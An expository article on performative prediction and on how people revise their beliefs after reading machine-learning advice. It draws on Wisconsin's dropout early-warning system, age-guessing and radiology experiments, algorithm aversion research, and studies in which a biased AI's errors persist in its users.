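# How machine-learning predictions change the beliefs and behaviour of the people who read them

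## From a model's output to a reader's belief and back

A predictive model is a program that developers fit to past data to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay, how busy a road will be at six o'clock, or whether a pupil will finish school. People who read the estimate may change their beliefs and behaviour, which can change the outcome the model estimated. Researchers call this effect of a prediction on its target "performativity". Developers may then use the changed outcome as data for the next version of the model, creating a feedback loop.

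The Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in Wisconsin's public schools is an unusually well documented case. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state's Department of Public Instruction ran the system from 2012 to 2023, scoring pupils years before they were due to graduate.

### A dropout score and what came of it

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated an eighth-grade pupil's chance, from 0 to 100, of graduating within four years of entering high school. It used more than forty facts about the pupil and her surroundings, including her test scores, race, family income and the size of her school. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page explains that a pupil with a score of 60 has a record very similar to those of earlier pupils, 60% of whom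 graduated on time.

The software then turned the score into a label by comparing it with a threshold of 78.5 and allowing for a margin of error. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), which used nearly a decade of the system's data, reports that this margin was about 3 points for the vast majority of pupils. A pupil who scored 75 was therefore labelled "high risk", because 75 plus 3 is still below 78.5. A pupil at 76 was "moderate" and a pupil at 82 was "low". Each year, about 11% of pupils were labelled high risk and 6% moderate.

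School staff could look up the results on a website. The main readers were high-school counsellors, who used them to sort each new intake. A counsellor who knows only that around 90% of Wisconsin pupils graduate on time has good reason to lower her estimate for a pupil labelled high risk, since fewer than 70% of pupils with that label graduated on time.

How she acts on the score is the least documented step. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first, but did not require it. Help could mean tutoring, counselling or something else. The department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on a score, and there was no systematic record of what they did.

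It is easier to study whether the labels changed outcomes, because the threshold created a natural experiment. Two pupils whose scores differ by a fraction of a point are practically alike, yet one can be labelled high risk and the other moderate. If graduation rates jump at the boundary, the label is the likely cause. Perdomo and colleagues applied this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to districts that logged on at least once a year. They estimated that moving a pupil from moderate to high risk raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6; 1,888 pupils). The estimate for moving from low to moderate risk was 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.1; 2,746 pupils). Both estimates are positive, as the department hoped, but neither excludes an effect of zero. They also apply only to pupils near a boundary; a pupil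 with a score of 30 might gain more or less from the label.

The department then used the outcomes to train later models. Every year it fitted a new model for each grade, using the five most recent cohorts with known graduation results. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used pupils who had been in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16. DEWS scores exist from 2013–14 onward, so three of those five cohorts had already been scored. If the labels led to help that worked, some pupils who would otherwise have dropped out appear in the training data as graduates, and the new model gives a higher score to later pupils with the same records.

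Suppose, using invented numbers, that 74% of pupils with a certain record graduate without help and 79% graduate with it. A model trained only on unhelped pupils gives them a 74% chance of graduating, which counts as high risk, so schools step in. A later model trained only on helped pupils gives such pupils a 79% chance, which counts as moderate risk, so schools help them later or not at all. Their graduation rate falls back toward 74%, and after some years they are labelled high risk again. The real effect of help is too uncertain to tell whether such a cycle occurred in Wisconsin, and the five-cohort window would have made it harder to see. The system will produce no further evidence for now, because the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) announced in a letter to district administrators that it was pausing the system and withdrawing the data, effective 12 October 2023.

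### Where the chain can break

None of these steps is automatic, and a prediction may not change what its reader decides. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment (n = 19,545) at a selective American college, where admissions officers read each application alongside an algorithmic score. The experimenters randomly varied which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score. The models often disagreed about the same applicant, but a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise the chance of admission on average, even where the disagreement was large. The experiment did not test what officers would do without a score, and the result may not apply to readers who lack the officers' expertise or access to the whole application.

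A belief can also change without any consequence for the person it concerns. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that a forecast of a student's marks does not improve them unless somebody acts, for instance by providing tutoring or money. This is true of a forecast nobody reads, but a reader's action may be subtler than a tutoring programme. In *Teacher Expectations Matter*, Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang used a national dataset in which two teachers had each stated how far they expected the same pupil to go in education. When the two disagreed, at least some of the difference must have come from the teachers, so the economists used these disagreements to separate the effect of an expectation from the pupil's own promise. They report "arguably causal" evidence that expectations affect how pupils fare. The expectations were the teachers' own and no model was involved,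 so the study is evidence only about the step from belief to outcome.

### Outputs and readers

DEWS produced most of the common kinds of output. The score was a probability on a scale of 100. The label was coarser, since pupils with scores of 20 and 75 were both labelled high risk. Sorting pupils by score gives a ranking, which shows their order but not how far apart their scores are. Other systems, such as language models, produce text. If someone asks a language model whether a pupil will finish school, it may answer in a paragraph with no numbers, and the reader has to decide how likely "probably" is.

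In Wisconsin, the people who read the predictions were usually professionals making decisions about pupils, who might not know the predictions existed. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black pupils from the state describe their shock at learning, in the second half of their junior year, that an algorithm had been colour-coding pupils green, yellow or red, and that race was among its inputs. Purdue University's Course Signals system, described in *Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level* (2016), instead showed each student a traffic light indicating their own chance of succeeding in a course.

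Sometimes the reader is the public. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that forecasts an empty road, which drivers then switch to and fill. In its other example, a video platform displays a video prominently because it predicts that a visitor will like it, and this makes a click more likely even though the visitor never sees the predicted probability.

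### Belief, loss and training

From here on, a belief is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person assigns to a claim. The counsellor's belief before she looks at the screen is her prior, say 0.90 that the pupil will graduate on time, and her belief afterwards is her posterior, say 0.70.

Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. A model is calibrated if, among all the pupils it scores at 0.90, about 90% graduate. DEWS was not calibrated, because its scores consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating. It was better at discrimination, which means ranking pupils who graduate above those who don't. Its AUC, the usual measure of discrimination, was 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Perdomo and colleagues call the miscalibration benign because schools used the scores to decide which pupils to see first, and the ranking was sound for the population as a whole.

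Loss is a penalty for a wrong forecast. If a model gives a pupil a 0.60 probability of graduating, the squared loss is (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 if the pupil graduates and 0.60² = 0.36 if the pupil does not. Training searches for the model parameters with the lowest average loss on past cases, and retraining repeats the search on newer ones, as the department did each year.

A forecast is performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. If the pupil graduates because a score of 0.60 led to her getting a tutor, the loss of 0.16 measures the forecast against an outcome that the forecast helped to produce.

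### Informing, distorting, and coming true

A prediction informs a reader when it brings her belief closer to the truth. If the label is the counsellor's only information about a high-risk pupil, she has learned something when her belief moves from 0.90 to about 0.70.

A prediction distorts a reader's belief when it moves that belief further from the truth. In the Wisconsin data, among pupils whose actual rate of on-time graduation was 80%, the typical score was around 35 for White pupils and nearer 60 for non-White pupils. Suppose a counsellor initially gives one of those White pupils a 90% chance of graduating on time, reads the score of 35 as a 35% chance, and moves halfway toward it. Her estimate falls to 62.5%, and her error grows from 10 percentage points to 17.5. Using the scores only to rank pupils wouldn't solve the problem either, because a school that started with the lowest scores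 would reach White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally at risk.

A prediction that only informs or distorts a reader's beliefs leaves the pupil's prospects unchanged. A prediction can also change those prospects, and so make itself true or false. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, the payments become harder to meet, and the applicant defaults. A hospital model that flags a patient as likely to be readmitted can make its prediction false if the flag leads to follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. Schools want this second pattern. Perdomo and colleagues write that a high-risk label ought to be a "self-negating prophecy". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses graduation forecasts as an example of an effect that the institution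 intends but that still complicates training and evaluating the model.

People confuse these effects because all of them appear in the comparison of forecasts with outcomes. If a loan officer expects a borrower to default and the borrower does, the officer's belief was accurate, but the record alone cannot show whether the borrower was already a bad risk or the interest rate made him one. An apparent error is just as ambiguous, because the forecast may have been wrong or may have prompted help that changed the outcome. For DEWS, most of the gap between a score of 35 and a graduation rate of 80% is probably miscalibration. Help from schools raised graduation by an estimated 5 points or so at the boundary, which does not account for the gap unless the help did far more for pupils with very low scores.

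Telling the effects apart requires knowing what would have happened under a different prediction. The comparison at the threshold showed this for some Wisconsin pupils, but few deployed systems have a threshold that allows such a comparison.

### The assumption of a fixed data source

Standard machine learning does not ask the question. Its central quantity is the risk of a model, meaning its expected loss:

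$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[\ell(\theta; z)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, z for one case (a pupil's record together with her outcome), ℓ for the loss, and D for the distribution from which cases come. Training adjusts θ to make the risk small. Writing the risk this way assumes that D does not depend on θ. Under this assumption, the model's predictions do not affect the pupils, so the same kinds of pupils arrive and graduate at the same rates whichever model the department deploys.

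*Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025) contrasts weather forecasts, which do not affect whether it rains, with a teacher's recommendation of a school track. The recommendation can affect which track the pupil chooses and how well she does there, so it may be self-fulfilling.

Ordinary testing cannot show how a new model will influence future pupils. Developers fit the model to part of the historical data and measure its loss on the rest, but the pupils in those data had all graduated or dropped out before the model existed. The model's influence appears after deployment as distribution shift, which means that new data stop resembling the old. Distribution shift can also have causes unrelated to any model. When schools closed in March 2020, for example, Wisconsin's pupils did not sit their exams, and the department had to carry older test scores forward.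 Developers usually retrain the model in both cases, but if a model caused the shift, the retrained one will change the data again.

Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, that any economic forecast published with enough authority would set off activity that changed the outcome. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make such forecasting possible. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, using bank runs as his main example. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, responded to the pessimists by proving that under mild conditions some public forecast will still come true after publication. Philosophers took up the problem under Roger Buck's term, "reflexive prediction". In 1963 Buck discussed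 an economist's forecast of a wheat glut, which does not occur because farmers believe the forecast and plant something else. If the forecaster corrects for their reaction, the farmers react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani answered in *Reflexive Prediction* that Buck had misunderstood their theorem. Philosophical interest faded in the 1970s, and statistics and machine learning developed without the idea until 2020. That year Juan Perdomo and co-authors, two of whom later worked on the Wisconsin study, published a framework in which the data distribution depends on the deployed model.

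## How far readers move toward a machine's prediction

Experimenters measure how far a prediction moves a reader by asking her for an estimate, showing her the model's output and then asking again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system. Sniezek and Buckley introduced it in 1995, and much of the later research was about advice from other people.

### Two measures of a changed belief

The simpler measure is weight on advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the reader covers:

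$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose a counsellor gives a pupil a 40% chance of graduating on time, reads a model's estimate of 70% and settles on 50%. She has moved 10 of the 30 points between her first estimate and the model's, so her weight on advice is one third. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the model and 1 if she had adopted its estimate.

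People usually give advice less weight than their own first opinion. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way from their first opinion to the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

An average weight can be misleading, because an average of one third could mean that everyone moved a third of the way toward the prediction, or that one person in three adopted it and the rest ignored it. Researchers also cannot calculate a weight for a label such as "high risk", which gives no number to move toward. The weight does not show how far readers should have moved.

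Bayes' rule provides that standard. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose the counsellor thinks a pupil has a 0.30 chance of dropping out, so her prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. A model then flags the pupil. If the model flags 80% of pupils who go on to drop out (its hits) and 20% of those who do not (its false alarms), a flag is four times as likely for a future dropout as for a pupil who stays. Multiplying her prior odds by this likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 1.71, or a probability of 0.63.

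Real readers may count the evidence for more or less than this. In 1980 the economist David Grether proposed a version of the rule with two exponents, written here as *d* and *b*:

$$\text{posterior odds} = (\text{prior odds})^{d} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{b}$$

When both exponents are 1, this is Bayes' rule. If *b* is 0.5, the counsellor under-reacts to the flag. The likelihood ratio of 4 counts only as 2, and she ends at 0.46 instead of 0.63. A *d* below 1 pulls her prior toward even odds, an error known as base-rate neglect. If *d* is 0.5, a prior of 0.90 counts only as 0.75.

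### Guessing ages with an AI assistant

Grether's rule assumes that the reader has some idea of how often the model is right. Readers of a bare recommendation often have none, and Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied what they do instead. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the process that produces the advice.)

The economists recruited 377 US residents online and showed each of them 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants reported the probability that the person was over 21 when it was taken. A pop-up message from an "AI Assistant" then read either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. The advice came from an age-recognition model and was right 76% of the time. Each participant had a chance of winning a $6 bonus. That chance depended on the accuracy of one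 randomly chosen answer, which was equally likely to come from before or after the advice. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of prior and posterior beliefs.

The researchers told 189 participants nothing about the AI. They told the other 188 that it was right about 76% of the time and better than most humans, and gave them a breakdown of its accuracy. According to the paper's text, this breakdown was by the person's true age, but the screenshot in the appendix shows it by recommendation.

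Participants did not change their belief in 78.6% of the pairs. When they did, they revised it by about 36 percentage points on average, and roughly nine in ten revisions went in the AI's direction.

How far participants moved depended on their prior beliefs. When their priors were at least 0.90 and the AI predicted "Over 21", the average change was only 0.008. When their priors were at most 0.10 and the AI predicted "Over 21", the average belief rose from 0.025 to 0.318. When their priors were at least 0.90 and the AI predicted "Under 21", the average fell from 0.976 to 0.776. Participants who leaned slightly against the prediction, with priors within 0.10 of 0.50, moved by about 0.08.

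Kovach and colleagues also estimated the prior beliefs beyond which updating stops. After the recommendation "Over 21", average beliefs did not change if the prior was above 0.620. After "Under 21", they did not change if it was below 0.310. These thresholds describe the group better than its individual members, since only 46.7% of participants showed a clear threshold for both recommendations.

Informing participants about the AI's accuracy made little difference. The upper threshold was 0.59 for informed participants and 0.64 for the others, while the lower threshold was about 0.31 in both groups. Both groups left 78.6% of their beliefs unchanged. One likely reason is that the uninformed participants had a fair idea of the AI's accuracy anyway. At the end, they estimated it at 67% on average, compared with 68% in the informed group.

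### Why Bayes-type rules predict the opposite pattern

The assistant's advice was "Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. A participant with a prior of 0.025 that someone is over 21 has odds of 1 to 39. Under Bayes' rule, this advice raises the odds to 2.75 to 39, a probability of 0.07. The same advice raises a prior of 0.45 to 0.69. Bayes' rule therefore predicts a move of 4 percentage points from the extreme prior and 24 from the moderate one, but participants moved about 29 and 8 points, respectively.

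The reasoning behind the rule is that someone who is nearly certain should have strong evidence, so one fallible recommendation should barely change their belief. Changing Grether's exponents does not alter this result. For any positive *d* and any likelihood ratio, the posterior odds approach zero as the prior odds do, and a participant who starts at exactly 0 stays there.

Kovach and colleagues compared a "quasi-Bayesian" model, which is Grether's rule plus a constant pull toward one answer, with two rules that need no likelihood ratio. Under the contraction rule, the reader mixes her prior with a fixed belief that represents the recommendation. For "Over 21", the estimated weights were 70% on the prior and 30% on a fixed belief of 85%. Under weighted inertial updating, the reader takes "more likely over 21" to mean "at least 50%". She keeps her belief if it is already that high and otherwise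 moves it part of the way to 50%. A subjective version lets the minimum differ from 50%, and the estimated minimum for the whole group was 68%.

The table shows the updated belief that each rule predicts for two readers who are told "More likely Over 21", using parameters fitted to the whole group. The observed value in the last column is approximate because it covers everyone with a prior between 0.40 and 0.50.

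| | Prior of 0.025 | Prior of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed average | 0.32 | about 0.53 |
| Bayes' rule | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Quasi-Bayesian | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Contraction | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Weighted inertial | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Weighted inertial, subjective | 0.29 | 0.54 |

The two non-Bayesian rules also did better on data the researchers had held back from the fitting. Their mean squared error was 0.0336, compared with 0.0402 for the quasi-Bayesian model, and they captured about 91% of the predictable variation in beliefs, compared with 42% for that model. Kovach and Tserenjigmid had helped devise inertial updating, so they had a stake in the result, but they registered its comparison with Grether-style rules before collecting the data. They added the contraction rule later.

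The evidence for the quasi-Bayesian model is weaker for individuals. When the researchers fitted the three rules to each participant separately, this model was the best fit for 37.7% of them, more than either of the other two. When they compared it only with the subjective version of inertial updating, it was the better fit for 37.7% of participants, and inertial updating was the better fit for 62.3%. People seem to differ in how they use advice, and no single rule describes them all.

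The extreme priors may also not reflect what participants believed. Participants typically gave their first answer within four seconds, and only 61.8% of those answers were on the right side of 50%. If someone who hastily answered "2%" held a belief nearer 20%, Bayes' rule would allow a much larger move. Kovach and colleagues tried a quasi-Bayesian model that allowed true priors to be less extreme than reported ones, but it still fitted worse than the other two rules.

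### Radiologists and a chest X-ray model

The people guessing ages had no special training and received advice without a number. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists, who received probabilities. The study first circulated in July 2023, and the latest version is dated 12 August 2026.

The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospital and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. The main analysis covers two broad kinds, one affecting the air spaces of the lungs and the other the heart and the centre of the chest. Depending on the experimental condition, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with predictions from a model called CheXpert, or with both. CheXpert was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used no clinical histories. The researchers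 measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The study combined three designs:

- 159 radiologists read 15 patients under each of the four conditions and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the model's predictions and then with them.

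The last two designs allowed the researchers to compare one radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI.

The CheXpert model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the model's by 18.3%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the model was confident that an abnormality was absent, but less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range, and these effects offset each other. Seeing clinical histories, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%.

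To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted Grether's rule to the estimates and found an exponent of 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the radiologist's own belief. They call this imbalance "automation neglect" and its opposite "automation bias". A reader with these exponents who starts at a probability of 0.30 and receives a signal with a likelihood ratio of 4 ends at about 0.40, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.63.

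Automation neglect cannot explain why predictions sometimes did harm, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer. The researchers attribute the harm to a second error, which they call signal-dependence neglect. A radiologist and CheXpert base their estimates on the same X-ray, so she has already counted much of the model's evidence.

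This can move her estimate in the wrong direction. In an invented example, an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the probability at 50%, and the model gives 30%. Taken alone, 30% is evidence for the abnormality, because it is three times the base rate. But the model's figure already reflects the shadow, so its lower estimate may well be a reason for her to lower hers. If she treats it as new evidence, she raises her estimate to about 59%, using the exponents above. Agarwal and colleagues found that the two ways of reading the prediction implied changing the estimate in opposite directions in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, seeing the prediction raised the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1.

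The model of updating with both errors fitted clearly better than versions without signal-dependence neglect, although the researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis. Radiologists varied widely, and 48% of them improved with the AI's help.

Both experiments found that people gave the AI too little weight. In the age task the fitted exponents were 0.51 for the advice and 0.78 for the prior, a milder case of automation neglect. Grether's rule reproduced the radiologists' average estimates well but failed badly for the faces. The form of the advice may partly explain the difference, since a probability is easier to treat as evidence of a certain strength than the words "more likely". But it may not fully explain it, because when Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the radiologists' data, they found "suggestive evidence" of the pattern that Grether's rule misses: when the AI was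 fairly certain, the largest moves again came from radiologists whose extreme priors it contradicted.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Neither experiment compared the AI with a human advisor. Earlier research that did had produced two apparently conflicting results. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", which *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* summarises as people discounting an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still outperforms the human alternative.

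*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Participants estimated a quantity from an image, or forecast the popularity of songs or romantic attraction. Researchers who were asked to guess the result expected the opposite. The preference weakened when participants were choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

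The two findings can both be true, because algorithm aversion originally meant a reaction to watching an algorithm fail. The age experiment offers only weak evidence of such a reaction. After participants stuck to an extreme belief against the AI's advice, they revised their next belief in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. Most of that difference disappeared once Kovach and colleagues accounted for some participants rarely revising their beliefs at all. However, participants never learned anyone's true age, so they could only suspect that the AI had made a mistake.

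A more recent meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), examined when each attitude appears, using 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the paper's authors works, people favoured AI when they considered it more capable than a human and the task did not call for personal treatment. Forecasting sales meets both conditions. People may still want a human doctor to diagnose skin cancer, even if the AI is more accurate (MIT Sloan, 2025).

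A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers on average resist AI modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. It argues that this resistance depends strongly on context, is changing fast, and often results from how researchers study it.

These averages are weak evidence of how far anyone's beliefs move. The *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* meta-analysis, for instance, pooled studies of attitudes with studies of behaviour, and people who say they prefer a human may still follow the machine. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, participants forecasting geopolitical events said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, but these preferences did not affect how much either kind of advice persuaded them. Persuasion depended mainly on how far the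 advice lay from their first estimate and how confident the advisor was.

The cleanest way to test whether the source of advice matters is to give people identical advice under different labels. In 2022, Vodrahalli and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from people. Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the four tasks in that study that required no expertise and found that participants updated similarly under both labels. They call the evidence suggestive. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) concludes from the wider literature that people's use of advice does not depend on whether the advisor is an AI or a human. The source may still matter in practice, because humans and models give different advice, and a language model can also argue for its answer.

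### When a large move is a mistake

None of these measurements shows on its own whether readers trust a model too much or too little. The counsellor who moved from 0.30 to 0.46 moved too little if the model flags 80% of future dropouts and 20% of other pupils. If it flags half of each group, the flag carries no information and she should not have moved at all.

Figures on how often people follow advice are even harder to interpret. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, and another study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. The second figure includes every case in which the judge would have made the same decision anyway, so it does not imply ten times the influence. The review also reports that some judges outperform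 the algorithm, so departing from the advice is not always a mistake.

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues which found that people relied too heavily on an algorithm when their own insight was worth more, and too little when it was worth less. In the age task, participants seemed unable to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Their thresholds for updating were almost the same when the AI was right (0.62 and 0.31) as when it was wrong (0.62 and 0.29). The share of their answers on the right side of 50% rose from 61.8% to 66.2% because the AI happened to be right three times out of four. If it had been consistently wrong about one group of people, readers who update this way would have adopted its errors, and they may keep such errors even after the advice stops.

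## How a biased model leaves bias in its users

Readers can learn a model's errors as well as follow them. First, people make judgements that lean slightly in one direction. Developers then train a model on those judgements, and the model leans further. New people see the model's outputs, and their own judgements later lean the same way, even on cases where they have not yet seen its answer.

The first two steps are common in medicine, where the "correct" answers in training data often record what clinicians did in the past. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* gives the example of doctors who habitually prescribed one antibiotic for pneumonia. A model trained on their records learns to recommend that antibiotic, even if another drug would have worked better.

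Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied the whole sequence in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

### From a bias of 3 points to a bias of 15

Psychologists showed fifty people groups of twelve faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The psychologists had made the faces by blending sad and happy photographs, so they knew the right answer, and exactly half the groups were more sad. Participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 3 percentage points. Most of this bias came from the first quarter of the task, when they answered "more sad" 57% of the time.

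Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups of faces. It classified the faces as "more sad" 65% of the time. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, its accuracy was 96% and its bias was 1 point, so the larger bias came from the human labels.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that 35 of 100 groups are plainly sad, 35 are plainly happy and 30 are hard to call. People label the plain ones correctly and call 18 of the hard ones sad, which makes 53 "sad" labels. If the network cannot tell the hard groups apart, it matches the most human labels by calling all 30 sad. This agrees with 18 of them, whereas answering "sad" at random 60% of the time would agree with only about 16. The network therefore labels 35 + 30 = 65 groups sad, and the bias towards "sad" grows from 3 points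 to 15.

The network amplifies the bias when it turns a probability into a label. If it instead gave a 60% chance of sadness for each hard group, its average output would be 53%, the same as the people's.

Glickman and Sharot changed the labels to test whether noise in them was responsible. When they flipped 3% of the correct answers to "more sad", the network's bias was 3 points. When they used random labels with the same slight lean, the network answered "more sad" every time, a bias of 50 points.

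### What people learned from the network

Another 50 people first judged 150 groups of faces alone and showed no overall bias. They then judged 300 more with the network as a partner. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change theirs. They changed their answer in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed, whereas people with no partner changed about 4% of their answers.

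The more important measure is the first answer participants gave, before they saw the network's answer for the same face. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. Participants started with no bias and ended with a bias of 11 points, nearly four times that of the people whose answers had trained the network.

A chain made up only of people did not have this effect. Fifty participants studied the original group's answers and then answered "more sad" 55% of the time. People who saw these fifty participants' answers developed no significant bias.

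The network may have had more influence than a human partner because it was more biased and more consistent, or because people defer to machines. Glickman and Sharot separated these explanations by telling some participants that the network was a person and others that a human partner was an AI. Each row of the table describes 50 people.

| Actual partner | What participants believed | Answers changed after a disagreement | "More sad" first answers, first to last block |
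|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 51% to 61% |
| AI | Human | 17% | 51% to 55% |
| Human | AI | 32% | 49% to 55% |
| Human | Human | 11% | No significant change |

Both the partner's answers and the label contributed to the learned bias. Whether people switched their answers depended mostly on the label. People who thought they had an AI partner changed about a third of the disputed answers, whether or not it was one. But the real network raised the share of "more sad" first answers by about 11 points, while the human partner labelled "AI" raised it by about 6. How often people switch to a partner's answer is therefore a poor guide to how much they learn from it.

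### Moving dots and pictures of managers

The second experiment ruled out copying more strictly. Participants watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage moved from left to right. Before seeing an algorithm's estimate, they decided how much weight to give it relative to their own. Each of the 120 participants worked with three algorithms. One was always right, one overstated the figure by about 25 percentage points on average, and one made equally large errors in no consistent direction.

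With the biased algorithm, participants' own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 at baseline. The noisy algorithm caused no significant shift, so the consistent direction of the errors mattered as well as their size. In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their bias averaged 5 points and grew by about 1 point per block.

The accurate algorithm reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 points to 13.5, and their estimates improved by 3.6 points in a follow-up that used only this algorithm. Participants seem to have treated each algorithm's answers as feedback on their own estimates, which helped them when the answers were right and misled them when they were wrong.

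Participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures the two had equal effects. People may therefore fail to notice a biased model's influence, even if they want to guard against it.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used program that generates images from text. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men, although only 44% of financial managers in the United States are men of any race. Participants chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task without receiving any advice. The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that looked at abstract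 patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%.

### Following advice and keeping its bias

Much of the research on biased AI measures only what people do while they can see the advice. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment in which people chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people, who were asked to pick character traits for strangers from their photographs. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes increased participants' existing bias, and those that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it.

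These effects are large, but a recruiter who follows a biased ranking today might choose fairly without it tomorrow. Researchers have to test people after removing the model to find out whether the bias remains.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, studied this effect with an invented disease. Participants saw images of tissue with dark and light cells and classified each sample as positive or negative according to which colour was more common. A fictitious AI labelled every sample correctly except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always mislabelled. People working without the AI rarely misclassified these samples.

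In the first experiment, students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten critical samples, compared with 0.7 for students without it. The second and third experiments added a phase without the AI. In the third, all participants worked both with and without it, some starting with the AI and others without it.

Vicente and Matute (2026) later repeated the test with a group that never had the AI's help, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. The table shows how often people misclassified the critical samples. For the third experiment of 2023, the comparison group is the people who had not yet used the AI, so their figure appears twice.

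| Experiment | With the AI | Comparison group | After the AI's removal | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second (199 people) | 35% | 6% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third (197 people) | 37% | 7% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third (162 people, no warning) | 35% | 4% | 24% | 6% |

The bias persisted in all three experiments, but to varying degrees. In the second experiment of 2023, errors on the critical samples fell by about half once participants no longer had the AI, which suggests that much of the original effect was simple compliance. In the third, the drop was too small to be statistically significant. Participants also differed widely. In the second experiment, the error rate with the AI had a standard deviation of 39 points, so some participants must have followed the bad advice nearly every time and others almost never.

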